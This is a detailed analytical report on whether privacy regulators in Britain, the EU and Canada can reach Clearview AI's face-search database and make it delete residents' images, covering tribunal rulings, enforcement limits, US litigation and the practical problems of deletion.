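The reported size of Clearview's database has grown from about 3 billion images in February 2021, when Canada's regulators reported, to the more than 70 billion the company now advertises. By the time the ICO wrote its penalty notice in May 2022, Clearview claimed over 10 billion on its website, and recent press coverage had put the figure at 20 billion. The company's website listed more than 50 billion by September 2024, and Vlačihová puts the total at over 60 billion in May 2025.

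These figures are rounded, and Clearview has a reason to overstate them because the size of its collection is a selling point. Still, they suggest that the collection grew steadily and that Clearview had not stopped scraping. Growing from 20 billion images in October 2022 to 50 billion in September 2024 would take about 43 million new images a day, and adding the next 10 billion by May 2025 would take about 41 million a day. Both rates are well below the 75 million a day that the tribunal heard about in 2022.

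By these numbers, Clearview added more than 90% of the images it now claims to have after Canada's regulators told it to stop collecting pictures of people in Canada. It also added most of the total after the Italian, British, Greek and French decisions.

Growth in Clearview's database does not alone prove that the company disobeyed any particular order. Each order covers the people of one country or province, so a company could delete every picture of someone living in France and still add billions of others. To do that, Clearview would have needed a way to find those pictures, and it says it has none.

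## Does a regulator's law apply to a company with no office in its territory?

Clearview's main legal defence against these orders is that foreign privacy laws do not apply to it, so it does not have to find or delete anyone's pictures. It has no office in Britain or the EU and says it has no customers there. British judges have examined this defence in detail, and the outcome depends on two provisions of the GDPR.

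### What the GDPR covers

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a company that processes personal data in connection with an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever its computers are. Article 3(2) extends it to companies with no establishment there if they process data about people who are in the EU and the processing is "related to" either offering those people goods or services or monitoring their behaviour within the EU (Article 3(2)(b)). The UK GDPR has the same rule for people in the UK. Clearview sells to police forces, not to the people in its photographs, so the British case is about monitoring.

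The GDPR does not define monitoring. Under Recital 24, part of its explanatory preamble, the question is whether someone tracks people on the internet, including the "potential subsequent use" of techniques that profile them. Under EDPB guidelines, holding data about a person in the EU is not enough, and collecting data online does not automatically count as monitoring.

Article 2 of the GDPR sets its material scope, meaning the kinds of processing it covers. Article 2(2)(a) excludes processing in an activity "outside the scope of Union law". National security is the standard example, because EU countries kept control of it when they gave the EU its powers. The UK GDPR contains an equivalent exclusion.

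### The First-tier Tribunal finds no jurisdiction

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's notices, chose to settle jurisdiction first. It heard the parties in November 2022 and ruled on 17 October 2023. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning.

The tribunal reasoned that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb, so behaviour covers what a person is doing but not her height or date of birth. The sample search results revealed people's jobs, relationships, drinking habits and arrests. In the tribunal's view, a police officer who uses Clearview to learn such things is monitoring the person, even with a single search, but an officer who only identifies her is not. The tribunal considered that Clearview itself did not monitor anyone, because computing templates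 and grouping similar ones is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour.

Clearview was still within the law's territorial scope. Article 3(2)(b) does not specify who must do the monitoring, and the tribunal thought that companies could otherwise escape the law by having one firm collect the data and another use it. Clearview's customers could not have monitored people this way without the database, which Clearview built only for that purpose.

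Clearview won on material scope instead. The tribunal accepted that all its customers did law enforcement or national security work outside the UK and the EU. Foreign governments' activities fall outside EU law, since no government should "bind or control the activities of another sovereign state". The tribunal placed Clearview's own processing outside EU law too, without explaining why a supplier should share its customers' status. Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers had pointed out at the time that Clearview is not a foreign government, as they recalled in *A clearer view of material scope* (2025).

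Jack Mulcaire, then Clearview's general counsel, welcomed the ruling, saying "Clearview AI is not subject to the ICO's jurisdiction," according to The Record's *UK ICO to appeal court decision Clearview AI*. The ICO applied for permission to appeal in November 2023. It learned only around October 2024 that the First-tier Tribunal had refused, according to updates to its *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023). The Upper Tribunal granted permission in January 2025.

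### The Upper Tribunal reverses the decision

Three judges heard the appeal in June 2025, and the campaign group Privacy International joined the case in support of the ICO. The judges ruled on 6 October that the ICO did have jurisdiction. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*.

The judges considered three readings of "outside the scope of Union law". The ICO argued that the phrase covers everything beyond the EU's powers, including the activities of foreign governments. Privacy International thought it covers only matters that member states have reserved for themselves. Clearview said it also protects private companies whose processing "intersects" with their customers' state functions. It argued that when an officer uploads a photograph and Clearview returns matches, the two sides' processing merges, so regulating Clearview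 would indirectly regulate foreign police.

The tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had repeatedly read the exclusions in Article 2(2) narrowly. In *Schrems II* (2020), it held that the GDPR covered Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States even though American security agencies might process the data afterwards. Clearview's barrister had compared the EU to a members' club. The judges accepted the comparison and added that a club would be unlikely to write rules about non-members. Foreign governments are still beyond the ICO's reach, but because of international law rather than Article 2(2)(a).

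The judges also rejected the idea that Clearview's processing merges with its customers' processing. The customer uploads a picture, and Clearview then searches its database and sends a report. These are separate steps, and Clearview had to scrape and index its photographs before any search could take place. International law can protect a private firm that acts as a government's agent. The Court of Appeal once held that a bullion bank had this protection as an agent of Mongolia's central bank. But Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent. It stressed its independence from its customers and accepted that foreign police could do their work without it.

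The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal on monitoring. The ICO's barrister gave the example of a hotel that runs a security camera in its lobby. The judges agreed that this is monitoring even if nobody watches the recording, because someone can look later if necessary. Automated collection, sorting and storage can therefore count as monitoring if the company does it with a view to profiling people later, even if another company would do the profiling. Clearview objected that it sorts its pictures by face, not by behaviour. The judges replied that anyone interested in people's behaviour would organise the records by person. They concluded that Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains.

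The tribunal's finding on monitoring is the most contestable part of its decision. A lobby camera records behaviour as it happens, whereas Clearview gathers pictures that people posted at various times for their own reasons. In *Soriano* (2021), a case about articles on an American news site, the Court of Appeal said that merely collecting data about someone's behaviour "might not" be monitoring. The tribunal's best answer is that Clearview also arranges the pictures so that a customer can find everything it has about one face.

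The judges also held that Article 3(2)(b) would apply to Clearview even if only its customers did the monitoring. Clearview's processing would still be "related to" the monitoring in the ordinary sense of being connected to it, because without the database the customers would have nothing to search. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, the GDPR applies both to a Canadian developer whose app monitors people in the EU and to an American firm that maintains the app. The tribunal acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the American firm follows the developer's instructions, while Clearview does not take instructions from its customers.

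Clearview relied on a presumption that legislation does not bind foreigners abroad unless its wording is clear, and argued that judges should therefore read the law as narrowly as its words allowed. Its barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading. The tribunal kept to the ordinary reading because Article 3(2) expressly covers companies abroad. The decision brought Britain back into line with European authorities, according to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025).

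### The appeal heard in October 2026

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025. The regulator took part in the hearing under its new name, the Information Commission (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*). The judgment still appears to be pending.

Rijo set out Clearview's three grounds using the written argument of an opponent, Privacy International. Clearview denies that it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, and that its processing is related to monitoring by its customers. It also argues that even if the processing is related, the UK GDPR does not apply, because the processing is part of a service to foreign states.

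The Commissioner defends the finding that the ICO had jurisdiction, and Privacy International supports his submissions on both monitoring questions. On the foreign-state argument, Privacy International says only governments can claim immunity, so a private company does not become exempt by working for them. It adds that Clearview "rightly" does not claim immunity for its own activities.

Because of that concession, the appeal fails if the court agrees that Clearview itself monitors people, whatever the judges think about its customers. To win, Clearview has to overturn that finding and then succeed on one of its other two arguments. The foreign-state argument looks the weaker of the two, because the Upper Tribunal had seen no authority extending immunity to an independent commercial supplier. The argument about customers' monitoring is also difficult, since two tribunals have rejected it.

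### Canada asks about the connection

In Canada, a province's constitutional power extends to a company outside its territory if there is a "real and substantial connection" between the province and the company's activities. Judges consider how the province, the subject of the law and the company relate to one another, and whether applying the law would be fair to the company and respect other jurisdictions. They do not need to find that the company monitors anyone, so Clearview's main argument in London would not have helped it in Vancouver.

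Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020. Before the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, it accepted that marketing its service in the province had created a sufficient connection for the province's law to apply. But it argued that the connection ended when the marketing did, since a company is entitled to leave a place whose rules it dislikes. Justice Iyer replied that a regulator can still make orders, including orders about future conduct, based on what a company did before it left. She cited a Quebec regulator that in 2017 sought five-year bans on people outside the province over an alleged share fraud in 2011–13.

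Justice Feasby, the Alberta judge who ruled for Clearview on free expression, had also rejected this argument. He said the rule of law would mean little if a company could avoid the consequences of an investigation by leaving. British Columbia's judges noted that the timing of Clearview's departure suggested the investigation had prompted it, and that the departure was only temporary, based on the evidence before the commissioner.

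For the period after July 2020, Clearview's connection to British Columbia was the scraping itself. Clearview said that collecting faces from the province was merely incidental to its business because it was indifferent to where people were. It also said it could not exclude the province from its crawling. Justice Iyer concluded from these two statements that the collection was not incidental, because a business that depends on collecting faces from everywhere and cannot leave any place out needs access to British Columbia as much as to anywhere else. An earlier case supported her. In it, a judge found that Google's crawler gathers information in the province even though Google had no servers or staff there.

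### Could every country then regulate the whole web?

Clearview argues that if one photograph of one person in British Columbia is enough for the province's law to apply, the law covers almost anyone who copies web pages. It gave the example of a foreign website that records the location of a visitor who happens to be in the province. In London it complained that trivial activity could bring a company under the whole "legislative behemoth" of the GDPR.

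Justice Iyer answered that Clearview's case was about the systematic collection of faces for sale, not "incidental touching" of someone's data. She did not say how much collection is enough. The Upper Tribunal declined to read a minimum amount of activity into Article 3(2)(b), and said that proportionality affects whether the notices were justified, not whether the ICO could issue them. A small foreign business that monitors a few people in Britain could therefore fall under the UK GDPR, so Clearview's warning has some force.

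The monitoring requirement still limits the law's reach considerably. A foreign archive that copies pages without organising them by person would be much harder to describe as monitoring anyone, and the tribunal's reasoning about Clearview's files would not apply well to it. The Canadian test does not require monitoring, so its limits depend more on how later judges distinguish systematic from incidental collection.

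A company like Clearview may face many regulators because it chose to collect faces everywhere. The trial judge in the Google case accepted that her reasoning might give every state jurisdiction over Google's search services, and attributed this to Google's choice to do business globally. The Supreme Court of Canada has since accepted that several regulators may pursue the same cross-border securities fraud. But if Clearview were right, a company could avoid a country's privacy law by scraping its residents' data from abroad, and those residents would have to rely on the law of the company's home country.

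Overlapping laws cause more trouble when one country's order changes what people elsewhere can see. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain websites from its results worldwide. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require Google to remove links from every version of its search engine when someone in the EU asks, although national authorities may order this after weighing the rights involved. Clearview cited the EU ruling to argue that data protection law stops at the border. The Upper Tribunal replied that the EU case was about how far Google's duty to remove links extended, and that nobody in it disputed that EU law applied to Google, which had an establishment in France.

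Deleting pictures of people in Britain would also have effects abroad. Clearview had customers in Brazil, Mexico and Panama when the ICO acted, and police there would no longer find those people in a search. But the order would not require Clearview to delete pictures of anyone else, or govern how those police forces investigate crime.

### Making a rule is not enforcing it

Clearview also argued in London that legislating for foreigners with no presence in the country is usually futile. The judges treated this as a question of interpretation and answered that the GDPR expressly covers some companies abroad, whether or not that is practical. They were deciding whether the ICO had the power to issue its notices, not how it could make an American company obey them.

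Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for someone, and the Canadian court used that term for what it was deciding. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make that person comply, for instance by seizing money or searching premises. A state can generally use it only on its own territory unless another state agrees to help. The UK GDPR may apply to photographs on a server in Virginia, but the ICO cannot send officials there to delete them.

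## What can regulators do when a company abroad ignores them?

A regulator can usually enforce an order by taking a company's money, without sending officials to its servers. If a company with a European office refuses to pay a fine, the national authorities can collect it from the company's bank accounts or property under local law. Experts told Solomon that European regulators had held Google, Amazon and Meta to account, but only because those companies are established in the EU. Such companies often appeal, sometimes for years, but they usually comply in the end. Facebook, which ran its European business from Dublin, agreed in 2012 to delete its European users' face templates after an audit by Ireland's data protection commissioner.

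Clearview has nothing in Europe to seize, so a European authority would need an American court's help, which none appears to have requested.

### Why an American court would probably refuse

No treaty obliges the United States to enforce the decisions of European privacy regulators, so each American state applies its own rules. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), prepared for the EDPB, sets out these rules. Clearview is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in New York, and both states have adopted a uniform law on foreign judgments. Under this law, courts recognise foreign money judgments, but not those for taxes, fines or other penalties. The exclusion reflects an old principle, also followed by English courts, that one country's courts do not enforce another country's public law.

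Since 1892 American courts have asked whether a judgment punishes a wrong against the public or compensates an injured person. A GDPR fine goes to the state and is meant to punish, so Kastlová concluded that American courts would very probably refuse to enforce one, even if a European court had confirmed it. Judges could in theory make an exception out of comity, the respect that courts show for the decisions of another country's courts, but Kastlová knew of no case in which they had done so for a foreign penalty.

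The closest precedent involves a French court that ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Its orders, like the CNIL's order against Clearview, set a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the orders unenforceable. In 2006 a federal appeals court in California thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce such a penalty, but it did not rule on the question because the French court had never imposed one.

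American courts are somewhat more likely to enforce a foreign deletion order than a fine, because the order doesn't demand money. They regularly recognise foreign non-monetary judgments out of comity, or respect for other countries' legal systems, and would probably treat a regulator's decision the same way if the company could have challenged it in court. But the order must not be punitive, the foreign authority must have had jurisdiction by American standards, and enforcing the order must not conflict with basic American policies such as free speech.

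Clearview could contest all of these points. The appeals court in the Yahoo case treated as penal any order that aims to deter misconduct or benefit the general public, and an order to delete a whole country's photographs arguably does both. Kastlová also doubted that collecting Europeans' public data from abroad creates enough of a connection with Europe. Her example was Locatefamily.com, which the Dutch authority fined €525,000 for having no representative in the EU. An American judge who recognised a deletion order would still choose the remedy under American law, and might not choose deletion.

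Foreign agencies sometimes recover money in American courts. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000 in costs from a securities regulator's fraud investigation, and a privacy regulator might try to recover its costs in the same way. People who win compensation in a European court could also enforce the judgment in the United States, according to the law firm Wyrick Robbins. These judgments would require Clearview to pay money, but not to delete any photographs.

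### Proposals to close the gap

In a 2021 study for the EDPB, published in 2023 as *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations*, outside experts said that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad. According to Solomon, they suggested two interim fixes: formal agreements between EU and non-EU regulators, and treating serious GDPR breaches like cross-border criminal matters. They also saw some hope in the American "act of state" doctrine. Kastlová called this misleading, because the doctrine only stops American judges from questioning what a foreign government does on its own territory and does not help that government collect a fine in the United States.

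Existing agreements between regulators are weak. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has signed non-binding memoranda with the Dutch and Irish authorities, and the Dutch one covers only conduct that is unlawful in both countries. Criminal law looks more promising, at least for gathering evidence, because the United States has binding treaties with EU countries on legal assistance in criminal cases. Privacy authorities could use these treaties only if a GDPR breach were also a crime.

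The gap remained in February 2026, when the EDPB published a second report by the same author. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) draws on answers from 18 authorities in Europe and in countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate. Half of them reported at most one formal case of enforcement cooperation in the past five years with a regulator outside the European Economic Area or its equivalent. About a third said they would benefit from help enforcing decisions against companies outside their territory. Kastlová recommended that governments negotiate treaties to recognise each other's decisions. Competition regulators have more developed agreements for sharing evidence and coordinating cases, so governments can evidently agree on cooperation when they want to, although sharing evidence is a smaller commitment than enforcing another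 country's fine.

Regulators would get only limited help if Clearview obeyed Article 27 of the GDPR and appointed a representative in the EU. A representative must keep a copy of the company's record of its data processing and answer regulators' questions, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2021). Having one would have spared regulators the failed deliveries in New York. But the EDPB's guidelines treat the representative as a channel for enforcement, according to an article on Mondaq. A regulator can hold the representative liable only for its own duties, such as keeping those records, and cannot make it pay Clearview's fines.

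### Customers and executives

Regulators can more easily reach organisations in their own country that use a face search engine. In February 2021 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined the national police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also told the police to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased the data they had sent it. The police could not ignore a Swedish regulator, but the order covered only data that officers had supplied, and the police had to rely on Clearview to delete it.

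The Dutch authority's 2024 threat to fine organisations that use Clearview works in the same way. The authority does not appear to have fined any. The threat may deter a Dutch police force from signing up, but Clearview loses no income if it has no EU customers, as it says. Its income comes largely from American agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and European regulators cannot fine them.

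The Dutch authority also said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the company could not be allowed to keep violating Europeans' rights and get away with it, PPC Land reported. The authority's theory is that directors are liable if they know about a violation, have the power to stop it and consciously accept it. It has made sure that Clearview's managers know. In April 2025 Solomon confirmed that the inquiry existed, but the authority refused to release its correspondence with Clearview, saying that even the file names would reveal too much. It has not announced a result.

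A personal fine would face the same obstacle in an American court as a fine on the company. It would mostly affect an executive who had assets in Europe or wanted to work there.

Criminal law goes further because it can restrict where a person travels. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. On 28 October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint under that section against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors brought charges, they could use EU-wide criminal procedures, so an executive might risk arrest when travelling to other EU countries as well as Austria. Extradition from the United States looks much less likely, because the conduct would normally have to be a crime there too.

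Section 63 carries up to a year in prison for using unlawfully obtained personal data with intent to enrich oneself unlawfully or to harm the people concerned. The complaint faces a serious legal difficulty because the section applies only if those people have a legitimate interest in keeping the data secret, and Austrian law excludes such an interest where data is generally available. Clearview would surely answer that every photograph came from a public web page. Prosecutors could reply that nobody published the templates, an argument European regulators have already used under Article 9 of the GDPR. They would still have to prove intent, which a regulator does not have to do to issue an ordinary deletion order.

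By early December 2026 Austrian prosecutors did not appear to have announced charges or dropped the case. Even without a conviction, a criminal investigation could help because it might let Austria ask American authorities for evidence of what is on Clearview's servers. How much help they must give depends on the treaty, and some treaties let the United States refuse if the conduct is not a crime there and getting the evidence would require a court order.

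The CNIL has also reportedly approached the FTC. US law allows the FTC to help a foreign agency investigate practices substantially similar to those the FTC can prohibit, subject to conditions such as reciprocity and the US public interest. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, though it cannot inspect premises in privacy cases. There is no public sign that it has helped the CNIL. Solomon noted that the current US administration tends to treat foreign penalties on American technology companies as unfair, so help seems unlikely for now.

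### Pressure from American courts

American plaintiffs have had more effect, mainly because of one state law. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a person can sue a company that collects her face template without consent and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Judges can also order the company to change its practices. A class of one million people could claim at least $1 billion. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated from Clearview's financial records that the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024.

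A court can no longer multiply these sums by the number of times a company scanned the same face. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that a 2024 amendment limiting each person to one recovery applies to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Even with one recovery per person, the total would be more than a company of Clearview's size could pay.

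The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled its BIPA case against Clearview in May 2022. According to Judge Hamilton (2026) in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview had previously sold searches to private companies and, according to the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit, had given access to political allies, including members of Congress. Clearview also built its filters for Illinois as a result of this settlement. The injunction limits who can search the database but does not require Clearview to delete it.

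The other lawsuits became a single class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the database. Settlement talks failed at first because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". The €90.5 million in EU fines therefore looks even harder to collect, since enforcing them in full might bankrupt the company.

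The two sides then agreed that the victims would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, an estimated $51.75 million, if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval. Each member of the Illinois group would get ten shares of the money, each member in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

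The deal did not require Clearview to delete any data or accept any new limits on its business. All eight original representatives of the class refused to sign, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Some of the original representatives' lawyers had wanted a settlement with only court-ordered restrictions, while others preferred to pursue Clearview's customers or litigate until it was bankrupt. Twenty-three state attorneys general objected to the deal, according to Biometric Update. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), a bipartisan group of states said on appeal that the deal should at least let everyone in the country opt out.

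Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made victims endorse the conduct they had sued over. The objection seems right about deletion, because a person with a stake in Clearview would profit as its database grew and lose money if a regulator succeeded in shrinking it.

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval of the settlement because every representative who had approved the division of the money belonged to one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated only for people in the rest of the country. Judge Hamilton saw no inherent problem with paying victims through a stake in Clearview or with leaving out an injunction. In his view, BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction, the ACLU settlement had already dealt with much of what Illinois residents could ask for, and the claims of people elsewhere were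 speculative because Clearview had copied only public photographs. Clearview was also unlikely to agree to give up its business model. The case has gone back to the trial court, where the parties may agree on a similar deal with better representation.

Hamilton also noted that Clearview had extended its opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric privacy laws made this necessary. The states he named included California and Virginia but not New York, Clearview's home state, where the senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026. Clearview can therefore change its practices when the law where it does business requires it. A New York law would be harder for the company to avoid than a French one, but it would force deletion only if legislators included that requirement.

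### PimEyes and sites with no known address

Clearview is in some ways easy to pursue because it has a known address, named executives and lawyers who appear in court. PimEyes, which sells face searches to the public for a small fee, is much harder to pursue. It started in Poland, where an EU regulator could have enforced an order directly, and later moved to the Seychelles. Solomon reported in 2025 that people believed it was a Belize company.

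The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, began investigating PimEyes in 2021 and opened proceedings for a fine in December 2022, but it does not appear to have announced one since. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about PimEyes in November 2022, and no resulting order is known. Regulators have made less progress against PimEyes than against Clearview, which received decisions but was able to ignore them.

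PimEyes also denies processing biometric data. It told IrpiMedia, Solomon's partner newsroom, that it uses "photo indexing" to compare images and find websites with similar content. It says it has added safeguards, including checks for searches involving children. If the software computes templates to match faces, the name of the technique matters little under the GDPR. A regulator would need access to the software to establish whether it does. Either way, PimEyes would need a lawful basis for processing the photographs.

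PimEyes has a weaker jurisdictional defence than Clearview because it offers searches to ordinary Europeans. This brings it under the GDPR's rule on goods and services, so regulators don't need to show that it monitors people. But this makes little difference in practice if the company is in Belize, since courts in most countries refuse to enforce foreign fines. Punishing customers is also unlikely to work well, because PimEyes' users are private individuals scattered across the world, and a regulator would have to find and fine them one at a time.

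IrpiMedia's reporters also tested smaller services that match faces against police mugshots, sex offender registers and online news archives. The reporters could reach some of these services through Tor, a browser that hides its users' locations. The services often operate anonymously from places such as Belize and take payment in cryptocurrency, so a regulator cannot easily trace their owners through a bank. The regulator would have to find out who runs a service before it could order the deletion of any data.

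## Can a company find and delete only the people a regulator protects?

Even a company that regulators can reach, and that wants to obey, has to work out which of its photographs an order covers. Hoan Ton-That objected to the French order by saying that a photograph does not show a person's citizenship. The order concerns residence, not citizenship, but his objection still largely holds for a single photograph with nothing attached. Clearview, however, keeps much more than that.

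### Clues in the records

How much the records help depends partly on the wording of the order. The French order covers people living in France, whereas the Greek authority ordered the deletion of data about people "located in Greece", according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*. A geotag, the coordinates that a camera writes into an image file, suits the Greek wording better because it records where someone was when the picture was taken, and that person may live in another country.

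Geotags are also rare. Clearview found a location in only 2% of the images it checked in 2022. If geotags were spread evenly, a person with ten photographs in the database would have an 18% chance that at least one carried a location (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Clearview could then use the face templates to find her other nine pictures, but it would still miss about four in five people with ten photographs. If 10% of images carried a location, as Ton-That had estimated earlier, it would miss about a third.

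Page addresses and captions can also suggest where a person lives. A running club's page might have an address ending in .fr or a caption that names Lyon, and a social media profile sometimes gives a home town. But the big platforms use the same web address everywhere, and a French news site also publishes pictures of visiting footballers. These clues would find many French residents but also include some foreigners. Only Clearview could measure how many of each, by testing the clues on its own records.

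Clearview could go further in identifying whom to delete, because it is already testing a tool that uses a face match to search for a person's possible addresses and employers. But running it on everyone would mean profiling billions of people to protect their privacy. The other thorough method would be to match the database against a photograph of every French resident. The government has something close to that in its passport and identity card files, but no data protection authority would want to give those to Clearview.

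### The burden on the person who asks

Clearview has preferred to let people identify themselves. In 2023, residents of a few American states, including Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia, could ask for removal if they sent a headshot, verified a government ID and provided any other information the company required, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023).

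This is more accurate than guessing from captions, but it works only for people who have heard of Clearview, and it requires them to give the company data beyond what it had already taken. Felix Mikolasch, the noyb lawyer, objected to the same pattern in Austria's order, which covered only one person. He told IAPP that Clearview's processing seems to be "only considered illegal if you complain".

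In January 2020, two days after the New York Times revealed that Clearview existed, Matthias Marx sent the company a photograph of his face and asked what it held on him. Marx is a Hamburg member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Clearview also asked for a government identity document. He ignored that request, but Clearview still sent him search results containing two pictures of him, and told him in February that it had deleted the photograph he had supplied. In May it sent a second set of results, which he had not asked for and which also contained eight pictures of other people. Clearview had apparently kept his photograph and searched with it again, according to *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), an account by the Chaos Computer Club and noyb on the website of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

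The Hamburg data protection authority at first rejected his complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply. It changed its mind after further submissions, and in August 2020 it ordered Clearview to answer 17 questions under threat of penalties. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, records a €10,000 fine that year for failing to supply information. Other countries separately imposed much larger fines over Clearview's database.

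In January 2021 the authority, HmbBfDI (2021), told Clearview that it was processing Marx's template unlawfully and asked it to delete the template and confirm this by 12 February. This was a hearing before an intended order, so Clearview could still object. The authority wrote that it could order deletion without a request from the person affected, a position the EU's Court of Justice confirmed three years later. It nevertheless protected only Marx, and it asked Clearview to delete his template but not his photographs. In *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021), noyb objected that every other European would have to file their own complaint. Leaving out the photographs was also a serious omission, because they were enough to rebuild the template.

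Solomon reported that Clearview told the Hamburg authority it had deleted certain data, presumably Marx's template. Solomon thought this appeared to contradict the company's position that European law does not apply to it. The authority closed Marx's case and in December 2022 decided on "No more supervisory measures", according to noyb's timeline. The timeline lists letters, calls and submissions over nearly three years, but no inspection of Clearview's servers.

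### Illinois and "best efforts"

Clearview had meanwhile shown that it could take some measures to protect a whole population. By December 2021, some months before its settlement with the ACLU, it had agreed in the Illinois litigation to take steps to stop acquiring the facial data of the state's residents and to block clients from searching the data it already had. When British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked about these measures, Clearview replied that it could not take similar steps for people in the province. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia noted that Clearview did not explain why.

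The Illinois filters disprove the strong version of Ton-That's claim, that Clearview can do nothing without knowing where each person lives. They are much weaker evidence that Clearview could protect most residents, because the search block depends on location data and so probably misses most pictures of people in Illinois.

The commissioner's order allowed for this uncertainty by requiring Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting, and to delete, the images and templates of individuals in British Columbia taken without their consent. Clearview argued that this wording was unenforceable because the commissioner had neither ordered the Illinois measures nor confirmed that they would be enough, and because it was unclear who counted as an "individual" in the province, as opposed to a resident.

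Justice Iyer rejected the argument in February 2026. She wrote that privacy regulators routinely order "best efforts" because the wording lets them fit the remedy to the organisation. The Supreme Court of Canada had approved the phrase in 2003, in a case about French-language schools in Nova Scotia. Because Clearview had never explained why Illinois was different, the commissioner could reasonably order the company to engage with him and satisfy him about what it could do.

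In practice, Clearview can no longer just say that finding the protected people is impossible. It has to show which clues it has tried and what they missed. But the court did not decide which efforts would be good enough, so Clearview could filter on geotags alone and call that its best effort. The commissioner would then have to reject that answer, and the two sides might well be back in court.

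### Would deletion end the business?

Britain's notice requires Clearview to delete UK residents' data, not just to make its best efforts. According to Burt, Clearview argued at the Court of Appeal in October 2026 that a deletion order could end its business.

People in Britain make up less than 1% of the world's population. They are probably over-represented online, but losing their images would hardly ruin a company that has 70 billion and no British customers. Clearview told the court in British Columbia that people there "likely form a miniscule proportion" of its data. The argument, which spells out the consequences of Ton-That's, therefore works only if Clearview cannot separate the British faces from the rest, in which case the only certain way to comply is to delete everything and stop crawling.

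A stronger objection is that if Clearview must delete British residents' data, it must presumably do the same for France, Italy, Greece and every country that follows. Its search engine would then be worth less to American police, who investigate many foreigners. But this is an ordinary commercial loss, which companies suffer whenever a regulator stops them from using something they had no right to take.

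Either version matters more at a later stage of the case. The three grounds of appeal that Rijo listed all concern whether the UK GDPR applies to Clearview, which has little to do with the cost of compliance. If Clearview loses, it can argue to the First-tier Tribunal that the notice is disproportionate, and the tribunal could ask for evidence of what the company has tried.

### The crawler comes back

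Suppose Clearview finds the runner from the race photograph and deletes every picture and template it has of her. The club's page is still online, so the next time Clearview crawls it, she will go back into the database, and the company will have no record that it removed her.

Clearview could keep that file's checksum, which reveals almost nothing about her, and use it to avoid collecting the file again. But a checksum matches only an identical file, so it wouldn't block a resized copy or a photo of her from next year's race. Blocking the page address wouldn't be enough either, because her face also appears on other pages.

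To keep a person's data deleted, a company needs a block list of faces. Whenever the crawler collects a new photograph, the system computes its face template and discards the photograph if the template is close enough to one on the list. The company must therefore indefinitely keep a template of anyone who asked to be forgotten. That person can consent to this, and a regulator could require Clearview to store the list separately and use it for nothing else. Marketing firms similarly keep the names of people who want no more letters, although a name is far less sensitive than a face template.

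A block list that protected everyone in France would give an American face search company a biometric register of the French population, which is roughly what the CNIL set out to prevent. Nobody could consent to that on behalf of the whole country. Block lists therefore suit individuals, and an order covering a whole population has to rely on filters that control what the company collects.

Matching also makes mistakes, and their number grows as more people ask for deletion. In an illustration with assumed error rates, not measurements of Clearview's system, one million people ask for deletion and each has ten photographs in a database of 70 billion. A strict setting misses 1% of a person's own photographs and wrongly matches a stranger's once in a billion comparisons. A loose setting misses 0.1% but wrongly matches a stranger's once in a million comparisons.

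| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| People who keep at least one photograph in the database | about 96,000 | about 10,000 |
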